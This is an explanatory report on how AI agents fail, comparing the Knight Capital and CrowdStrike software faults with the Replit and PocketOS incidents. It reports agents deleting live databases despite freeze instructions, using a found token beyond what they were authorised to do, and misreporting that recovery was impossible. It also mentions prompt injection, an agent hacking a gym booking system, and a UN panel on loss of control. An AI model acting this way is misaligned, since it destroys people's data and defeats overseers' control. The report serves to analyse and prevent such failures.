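# When AI agents fail: from security failures to loss of control over decisions

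## What an AI agent is and what losing control of its decisions means

An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) connected to software that lets it use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The tools may be a web browser, an email account, a company's database or a computer's command line. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, gives nearly the same definition in its *Preliminary Report*, describing an agent as a system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools available to it.

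Companies were leaking passwords, leaving networks open and shipping faulty updates long before AI agents existed, and engineers have settled terms for such failures. With an agent, a failure like this can lead to a series of further actions. A password left in the wrong file does nothing by itself, but an agent that finds it may use it, choose its next action based on what the password opened, and continue this way without a person approving each step.

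*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses verbs such as "select" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without claiming that the software has intentions or consciousness. These verbs have the same meaning below.

### The agent's cycle

An agent runs in a loop of input, decision, tool use and feedback, as *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes it. For example, an agent might be given only the one-line instruction "free up space on the shared drive".

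1. The software around the model assembles the input: the instruction, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model produces text that proposes an action, for example a command that lists the largest folders.
3. The software runs the command. One such action is a tool call.
4. The result, here a list of folders and their sizes, joins the record, and the loop starts again.

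The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, when the software reaches a limit on steps or spending, or when a person stops it. The model has no direct access to the drive. It produces text, which the software turns into action, so an operator can add a check between steps 2 and 3 that holds certain commands until a person approves them. Staufer and colleagues found that developers use such checks selectively. Some coding agents ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as payments.

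An agent uses whatever its tools return, right or wrong, to make its next decision. Some of that material comes from strangers, since agents read web pages, emails and other people's code. In an attack called prompt injection, someone adds text to this material that is written to make the agent treat it as an instruction. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, attackers who hid instructions this way got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

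Now suppose the shared drive holds a folder called "old_exports", which the accounting department still uses despite its name. An employee describes the folder to a chatbot and asks whether it is safe to delete. The chatbot wrongly says yes. The folder is still intact, so the employee can open it, see that somebody saved a file there yesterday, and ignore the advice.

When the agent is given the same job, the model makes the same mistake, but its output is now a command, and the software runs it. The folder is deleted before anyone reads the model's reason for deleting it. That night an accounting program fails because it cannot find the folder, and the agent receives the error message as new input. The agent, still working, creates an empty folder with the same name to clear the error. The accounting program then runs without an error and produces totals of zero.

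The two mistakes are equally bad as judgements, but a person can catch the chatbot's before it has any effect. The agent's mistake takes effect before anyone reviews it, and in this example a repair has partly covered up the evidence by then. Staufer and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that chatbots often do harm when a user acts on their output, whereas agents can do it directly. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a law article about halting AI systems, that such errors "no longer merely misinform; they produce effects".

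The chatbot's user can check the answer but may not do so. People often mistake a fluent answer for a reliable one, and many would have deleted the folder.

### From answering to acting

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used products, gives a fair picture of how far this shift had gone by the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer as well as read them. Twelve of the products were chat applications with tools attached, thirteen were platforms for automating office work, and five worked mainly through a browser or directly on a phone or computer. Twenty-four of the 30 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

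Several of the office platforms start an agent without a request, when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and no person takes part while it runs. Two of the five browser agents offered no easy way to intervene between the request and the result. People want agents because they can work unattended. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that agents are distinctive because they carry on with the job while their user takes a shower or sleeps.

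Public evidence about the agents' safety is limited. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and they found no information about third-party testing for 23. The researchers read public documents and wrote to the developers but ran no safety tests, so a company may well have tested its agent and kept the results private. Private results are little more useful than no results to a customer deciding whether to give the agent access to a shared drive.

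According to the Index, twenty products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop option even though they ran on their own, and some business platforms only let users halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Products change quickly, so some of these gaps may have closed since. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It prefers assigning people to tasks that have high uncertainty or that no automatic check can yet verify.

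### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have a standard account of how computer systems go wrong. Its best-known version, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines correct service as the system doing what it is for. A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state, including stored information and the computation under way, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error.

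A cleanup script shows how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. The script should delete files that nobody has opened for 400 days, but the programmer typed 40. The wrong number is the fault. It can lie dormant for months, until the script runs when some file was last opened between 40 and 400 days ago. The script then lists files it should have spared, and that list is the error. When the script deletes those files, the service fails. If a later check rejects the list, no failure occurs, which is why engineers put so much work into catching errors before they cause failures.

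The chain of fault, error and failure partly fits the agent too. The error is the false statement in the agent's record that nobody uses "old_exports", and the failure is the deletion. The fault is harder to identify. It could be the model's tendency to guess a folder's purpose from its name, the vague instruction, or the setting that let the agent delete without approval. A fault is by definition an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, so identifying it is a judgment that investigators make and can dispute.

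Avižienis and colleagues also say that a service may fail either by breaking its specification or by following one that did not adequately describe what the system was for. An ordinary program's specification may run to many pages, but an agent's may be a single sentence. An instruction such as "free up space on the shared drive" leaves out nearly everything the operator would have objected to.

### Technical fault, security failure, loss of control

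Three kinds of breakdown recur in agent incidents, often tangled together.

A *technical fault* is a defect in a component or its settings that makes the system depart from its specified behaviour. The script with 40 in place of 400 has such a fault, and it will make the same error on every run until somebody corrects the number.

A *security failure* is a breakdown in the protection of a system or its data. For example, if someone pastes the password of a shared drive into a public web page, a stranger can use it to copy the payroll, even though the drive is working as designed.

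In a *decision-making loss of control*, an agent selects consequential actions that its operator did not authorise and cannot reliably prevent, stop or undo. Suppose the settings keep the cleanup agent out of the payroll department's folders. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in with it and deletes those folders because they are large. The operator doesn't find out until morning, and there is no backup.

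That password should not have been in the file, so this case also involves a security failure. Moving the password somewhere safe closes one route, but the agent may find another on its next run, because nobody programmed it to take the first one. An investigator who records only the exposed password gives an accurate account but omits how the agent came to delete the folders.

The UN panel made a related distinction in September 2026, in a brief about OpenAI's test agents breaching the company Hugging Face. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, an AI system that lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake improves when its makers make it more competent or fix the specific fault. A capable system whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions does not improve that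 way, and better planning can make it worse. Researchers call this second problem misalignment.

Misalignment can cause a loss of control over an agent's decisions, but the definition above does not require it. A mistake can also qualify if the action is consequential enough and nobody can prevent it, stop it or repair the damage. The loss of control may also start with an attack, when an outsider has planted the instruction. It is useful to separate the cause from the loss of control itself, because people who agree that an operator lost control often disagree sharply about why.

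### Access and authorisation

Access is what the technical settings let an agent do. Authorisation is what the operator meant the agent to do, which is often narrower. For example, a plumber with the master key to a block of flats has access to every flat but is authorised to enter only one.

A file server allows or refuses a command by checking the account's stored permissions, and it has no record of what anyone intended. This seldom matters with an ordinary script, because the script does only what its code lists, however broad its account's permissions are. But an agent chooses its next action from everything it can access, so it could use any unneeded permission that nobody removed.

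Restricting an agent's access to match its authorisation is a good remedy that operators could apply far more often, but an exact match isn't always possible. A cleanup agent needs permission to delete useless folders, and no file server setting can distinguish them from useful ones. Access can also grow during a task. An agent that finds an administrator's password can do much more than before, even though its authorisation hasn't changed.

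The older vocabulary relies on the same idea. Avižienis and colleagues define security partly as the absence of improper alterations to a system, where "improper" means "unauthorized". Applying that definition requires knowing what was authorised. When an agent works from a one-line instruction, people may have to reconstruct this afterwards.

An operator also cannot authorise actions on things that belong to others. Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. The man had asked for a place in a class, but he had no right to authorise the cancellation of someone else's reservation.

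### What can be put back

Actions differ in how fully they can be undone. A *reversible* action can be undone exactly. If an agent moves a folder, for example, a person can move it back. A *compensable* action can't be undone exactly, but a further action can make up for it. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the supplier can send a refund, though both transfers, and perhaps a bank fee, stay in the books. An *irreversible* action can be neither undone nor compensated for. Once an agent has posted private medical records and strangers have copied them, no later step can restore the privacy.

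Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. If a backup from last night exists, a deleted folder can be restored, except for the work people did this morning. An email can be cancelled during the few seconds it waits in the outbox. Sequences of actions are harder to reverse because other people and programs build on each result, so ten steps that could be undone individually may not be reversible together. Su and colleagues list "irreversible tool chains" among the failure modes of agents for this reason.

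Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports that in the Pilates case, the agent later produced an apology but could not put the other customer back on the list. Banyan Hill publishes an investment newsletter, and some details of its account differ from Anadolu's, so the story is best treated as an illustration. It shows that an agent able to take an action may lack the access needed to reverse it, though the gym's staff could perhaps have restored the customer's place in a minute.

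### What people mean by "loss of control"

"Loss of control" covers a wide range, from an agent that ignores an instruction to the end of human power over machines. Below, it means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the release that accompanied the September brief. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* called it a practical threshold, which is an apt description, though the release does not use it. The definition does not require superhuman intelligence or a lasting situation, so it includes cases where operators lose control of an agent and regain it within days.

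The word "reliably" matters because an intrusion can end when an outsider happens to notice it, even if the operator had no dependable means of ending it. For the same reason, the panel finds that stopping the Hugging Face breach gives no assurance that people can keep agents under control. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Those incidents include many systems that are not agents, and the results depend on how accurately the models coded them. In the incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, mostly the technical capacity to stop the agent was missing.

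Broader uses of the term include much smaller events. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times cited a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Such counts are easy to over-interpret. Banyan Hill notes that the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks such reports, relies on public posts on X, and that its total would rise with the number of users even if agents failed no more often. The Observatory also counts cases where an AI lies to its user or skips an instruction, which does not necessarily mean that people were unable to stop it. In October 2026 United States agencies used a narrower term, "control incident", for significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's limits or oversight.

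The most extreme case is a permanent loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked, according to the Hindustan Times, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Nothing that happened in 2026 was a loss of that kind. Thickstun says the scenario in which AI quickly outgrows all human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass".

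People disagree about whether the smaller losses are evidence for the larger one. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far the incidents alone support the stronger claim. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and its page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date. The panel also does not take that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

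We can learn a good deal from the incidents without settling the matter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on extrinsic factors, such as what people use a system for and the environment they deploy it in, arguing that researchers still understand too little about how a system's own capabilities and propensities contribute. Operators can inspect access, oversight and backups today. This report therefore uses "loss of control" in the panel's practical sense from here on, and calls the permanent kind "permanent loss of control".

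### Six questions for every case

The incidents that follow range from a trading firm's faulty software to agents in a laboratory test. To make them comparable, we ask the same six questions about each.

1. What failed first? It may be a component, a protection, an instruction or a judgement by the model.
2. What chose the next step: fixed code, a person, an attacker or the agent?
3. Under what access did it act, and how much of that access had the operator authorised?
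4. How far did the effects spread through connected systems, accounts or other agents?
5. How long did it take until someone noticed, and how much longer until someone stopped it?
6. What could people undo exactly, what could they only make good, and what was lost?

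## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: two conventional faults for comparison

Two failures of ordinary software provide a baseline for the agent incidents. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital mistakenly traded shares worth billions of dollars, and in 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Neither failure involved an AI agent, so any feature these failures share with the agent incidents can't be unique to agents.

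### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main public account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm.

The failure happened in Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares for a customer, the router might order 600 on one exchange and 400 on another. It had to count the shares already bought, or it would keep buying after the customer had all 1,000.

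Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in its router, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function relied on a counting step to stop sending orders. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved that step to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody tested Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders without end if anything had started it, but nothing did for seven years.

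In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. New code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but the programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched the old function on. An order marked "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code. From 27 July Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

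Knight had a warning that morning. From about 8:01 until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The emails look more obvious in hindsight than they would have in a full inbox, but Knight had almost an hour and a half after the first one to find the missed server before the market opened.

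When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. The SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders when it announced the settlement, but its formal findings count them as completed trades.

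As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts. They couldn't tell where the shares were coming from because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

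The technology team therefore looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they undid the latest change, a sensible first response to most software trouble, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. But that code was the only thing that stopped the flag from starting Power Peg. As marked orders kept arriving, the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

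Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had never meant to buy. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, which it would have to buy back. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to Daily Maverick, and only those trades at least 30% away from the opening price. Knight had to close the remaining positions by trading. Popper (2012) reported the next day that the firm had lost $440 million doing so, and the SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million.

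Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so other people trading those stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note on the regulator's response, quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as crediting circuit breakers with limiting the impact. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a stock after a sharp price move, whatever caused it.

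Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. The loss Knight announced within a day of the failure was close to the SEC's figure.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, defended this design at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). He said a security product needs kernel access to see everything that happens on a machine and to notice when an intruder tries to switch the product off. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary application usually stops only that application.

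CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out descriptions of new threats 10 to 12 times a day, to all customers in one session, because it regarded these files as data, not code. One of these files caused the crash. Falcon also uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the faulty file was separate from that part of the product, and Meyers testified that AI had not made the decision to release it.

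CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input fields listed in a feature's definition and the 20 values the sensor's code supplied. The company had added the feature in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data.

The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because the sensor never had to read the 21st value. Each threat description specifies what to look for in each field, and a field can contain a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike's tests all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did four live updates that worked in March and April.

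On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more descriptions, one of which set a specific criterion for the 21st field. A checking program approved it because the program was also written as if the sensor would have 21 values. On customers' machines the sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read whatever lay in memory after the end of the list, treated this as the address of text and tried to read the text there. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

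The file went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows machines that connected only after that were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. (Microsoft dates the release to 18 July, which it still was on the American west coast.)

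The small percentage understates the disruption, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries and some emergency call systems stopped working properly. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. The sensor starts early when a computer boots, so many machines read the bad file and crashed again before they could download the good one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart first, preferably with a network cable, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi and might give the download time to finish. If that failed, somebody had to repair the computer by hand, deleting the file without starting Windows normally. If the disk was encrypted,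 they might also need a recovery key. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi pointed out that in rural areas it could take days just to get the right technician to the machine.

People began repairing the 8.5 million crashed computers by hand, but CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, and Meyers testified that most of the recovery came through them. CrowdStrike, which was responsible for the outage, reported that by 29 July the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number the week before the update. That figure includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it doesn't measure the share of crashed machines that were working again.

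### Speed, spread and damage without an agent

Both failures were technical faults in the sense used above and involved no attacker, yet they had most of the features that make agent incidents alarming.

Nobody approved the individual steps in either case. Knight's router completed about 1,500 trades a second, far more than any person could have reviewed, and CrowdStrike's customers could not choose when a threat description reached their machines. As the SEC put it, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A clerk who bought the same shares twice by mistake would have cost Knight very little.

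Both failures spread, but by different means. CrowdStrike sent one faulty file to millions of computers at almost the same time, without any computer infecting another. The effects then reached passengers and patients who had probably never heard of the company. Knight's fault began on a single server, affected other investors through share prices, and spread to Knight's healthy servers when the company tried to fix it.

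In both cases, the software could also do more than it was authorised to do. Knight meant its router to fill customers' orders, but the firm had no automatic limit on its total exposure to stop the router from trading billions of dollars on Knight's own account. CrowdStrike's customers wanted protection from attackers, and to get it they gave the sensor enough access to crash the computers it ran on.

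Much of the damage remained after each company stopped the cause. Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares after the router stopped, and CrowdStrike's customers spent days restarting computers after the company had withdrawn the file. Deleting the file fixed a computer, but travellers had already missed flights.

Knight's failure was fast and sprawling, nobody could fully undo it, and it happened more than a decade before the current AI agents. An example of such a failure is therefore not enough to show that agents pose a new kind of risk. Many of the remedies are just as old. The SEC found that Knight needed a second person to check the installation, a comparison between the orders entering and leaving the router, and clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. CrowdStrike now releases threat descriptions to a small group of machines before sending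 them more widely. An operator could take all of these precautions with an agent, and they would probably prevent a good deal of harm.

### A fixed behaviour and a removable defect

The main difference from AI agents is that fixed code chose the next step in both of these cases. Power Peg repeated one procedure for every marked order. The router selected among exchanges, but by rules that programmers had written. It could not have responded to a blocked connection by finding another employee's password and trading through that person's account. If Knight had disconnected the router from the market at 9:35, the trading would have stopped immediately.

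The CrowdStrike case is direct evidence of this. Once people removed the bad file from a computer, it started normally, and the sensor did not restore the file or crash Windows in some other way.

Even Knight's failed repair fits the pattern. The staff misunderstood which code was preventing the fault, so their repair made the other seven servers fail in the same way as the eighth. The router did not adapt to the repair, although an agent might have.

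Fixed behaviour also makes a defect easier to find and remove. CrowdStrike traced the crash to a single machine instruction and showed the list in memory, with 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one. Anyone with the same sensor and file could reproduce the crash. The company then changed the sensor to supply all 21 values, added a check that blocks any read past the end of the list, and limited the 21st field to wildcards. Any one of these changes would have prevented the outage. CrowdStrike says the same scenario is now "incapable of recurring", and the claim is credible for this exact fault.

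This advantage has limits. Knight's engineers could not find the fault during the 45 minutes of erroneous trading, even though it was in code they could read. Ordinary testing had also missed both faults, each of which depended on several mistakes coming together.

Fixing one defect does little to prevent the next, either. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". The software industry has a similar record. Swalwell told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the security firm Symantec began releasing updates gradually after a faulty one crashed its customers' Windows computers in 2007. In 2024, CrowdStrike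 was still sending its threat descriptions to all its customers at once.

CrowdStrike's response to its fault went further than Knight's had in 2011. The company added a check to the tool that builds the sensor. The check compares the number of fields in each definition with the number of values the code supplies. CrowdStrike then ran it on all the other definitions, on every platform, and found no other mismatch. A complete search was possible because the defect was a mismatch between two numbers, which a program can compare.

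## Replit, 2025: a coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the live database of an app it was helping to build, although its user had told it to stop making changes. The agent had access to the database, and the command it ran worked correctly. The deletion therefore had no defect behind it like the mismatch between two numbers that caused CrowdStrike's outage.

The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for people who start business software companies. He was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests, a practice called vibe coding. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts on X, his screenshots of the agent's messages and a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

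### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin enjoyed his first days with Replit and called it the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Then he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with invented data and false test results. He ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The order included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to the messages in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). According to the account SaaStr published, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

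On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. In its messages, the agent reported running a command called "npm run db:push" without asking. Developers usually give that name to a script that changes a database's structure to match the program's code, which can remove whole tables. The agent said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr later repeated those figures.

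Replit has a rollback function that returns an app to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that it would not work for the database and that all earlier versions were gone. He tried it anyway, and it restored the data. (Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", but Lemkin's own post credits the rollback.)

Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback included database changes. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had explained the method on the website of Neon, the company that then supplied Replit's databases. Neon recorded every change to the data and typically kept that history for up to seven days. To return an app to noon on Tuesday, for example, Replit asked Neon for the database as it stood then and replaced the current version with it. The agent's command had changed the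 current data but left the history intact.

On 20 July Masad wrote that the agent had deleted live data while working in development, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit had been using a single database for both an app's tests and its live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company then began giving each app separate databases for tests and live data, at first in a trial version. Masad also promised a planning mode, in which users could discuss their software with the agent without letting it change anything.

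According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads a copy of it instead. The agent can change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves without reading could still lose a table.

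### No component was broken

The incident involved no obvious technical fault. The database accepted a valid login and carried out a valid command. The shared database was a poor design, but it worked as Replit had built it. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes Fast Company as writing that the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure".

The failure was the model's decision to run the command during a freeze, which disregarded a plain instruction. With Lemkin's permission and a separate test database, the same command could have been routine. Replit's engineers had no faulty line of code to correct, because no specification lists the commands that a language model should produce in every situation.

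### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's instruction was text in a conversation, only one part of the input the model used to produce its next command. An instruction in capital letters may make a forbidden command much less likely. But nothing in Replit's system checked the command against the instruction before running it, and the database server never received the conversation.

An enforced limit works outside the model. If Replit had switched the agent's database account to read-only when the freeze began, the server would have rejected the same command from the model. Neither Lemkin's freeze nor Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit was enforced in this way.

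Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July. He reported that the agent broke it seconds later, and posted that apps like Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce one.

### The agent's account of its own action

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95. Newspapers widely quoted these replies, but the replies are weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

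A model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. It can copy facts from the record, such as which command the software ran and what the database returned. But the record may contain no reason for the command, and the model can't reliably inspect the computation that produced the command. Lemkin's question also contained the accusation, which made an admission a likely continuation. The word "panicked" may have appeared only because people often use it when they explain a rash act.

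The agent was just as definite about the rollback, but it was wrong. SaaStr describes this as deception and says the agent also tried to conceal the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports a simpler explanation from Masad, who said the agent made the rollback mistake because it did not have access to the right internal documents. If so, the agent may have guessed wrong without intending to deceive anyone. The false statement nearly persuaded Lemkin's team that the data was gone for good.

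Database server logs are better evidence because they can show which account sent which command and when, although even a complete log would not show why the model produced the command. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened.

### PocketOS, 2026: one request deletes the data and the backups

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the data.

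The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it ran into a login that did not match. According to Crane, it then took three steps.

1. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
2. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It used the token to send Railway a deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.

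PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. The volume held both the company's live data and Railway's backups of that data, so the same request deleted both in nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent to explain, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That may be true, but this "confession" has the same weakness as the one Lemkin received. The evidence for the token and the request is better, because Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to send the request. He adds that Railway's system responded to the agent as it would have to a CI job, an automatic program that tests and installs software.

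PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions had both required the agent to avoid destructive commands. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Limits in software can fail too. In a December 2025 case that Crane cites, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A Cursor employee blamed a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. If so, this was an ordinary technical fault that Cursor could find and fix.

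At first Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway recovered the data, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all of it back. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying it keeps off-site backups in case of events such as natural disasters or a data centre failure. Those backups survived the request that deleted everything in the volume.

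Neither Lemkin nor Crane could prevent his agent's deletion. Lemkin could restore his data himself once he ignored the agent's advice, but PocketOS had to wait for its supplier to find a copy that Crane didn't know about, so the PocketOS deletion is the clearer case of a decision-making loss of control.

### How engineers make deletions reversible

One method is to stage changes, so that the agent works on a copy and someone reviews the result before it replaces the original. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a version for files. The original folder is a read-only lower layer, the agent's writes go into an upper layer, and the agent works with a merged view of the two. If the agent deletes a file, the deletion can be recorded in the upper layer. To reject the work, the user discards that layer. The originals are safe until someone accepts the changes, so the protection depends on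 how carefully that person or program checks them.

Delayed deletion protects data by hiding it when a delete command goes through and erasing it only after a set period. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway waited 48 hours to erase a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but erased it immediately if a program sent the request. It now waits 48 hours in both cases. Replit waits seven days before erasing a live database that a user has removed.

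A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time and the agent cannot cut the delay short. It also covers only the kinds of deletion its designers planned for. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command inside the database asked for the same help as PocketOS. A reply called the cases "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards applied to deleted volumes, whereas this customer's volume still existed and only its contents were missing.

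Backups protect against both kinds of deletion if the company keeps them in another place, under an account whose password the agent cannot obtain. Ideally the main system can add new backups there but cannot delete old ones, so a stolen or misplaced token does not endanger them.

Restoring a nightly backup can still lose a day's work. Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss. Railway's documentation describes how it works for Postgres, a widely used database program. Postgres writes each change to a log, and Railway copies the finished pieces of the log to separate storage. If an agent deletes a table at 15:20, the operator loads the last full copy from before the deletion and replays the logged changes up to 15:19. Replit's *Data recovery* describes the same method for live databases, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

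On Railway, restoring an old backup removes any newer ones, so a person who picks the wrong date in a hurry may lose a better copy. Replit makes the user type "restore" before restoring data. Crane wants similar checks before a deletion, such as typing the volume's name, but an agent that controls a browser or a command line can type a name too. He also suggests approval by text message or email, which would be a stronger check as long as the agent could not read the messages.

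### What a restored database leaves unrepaired

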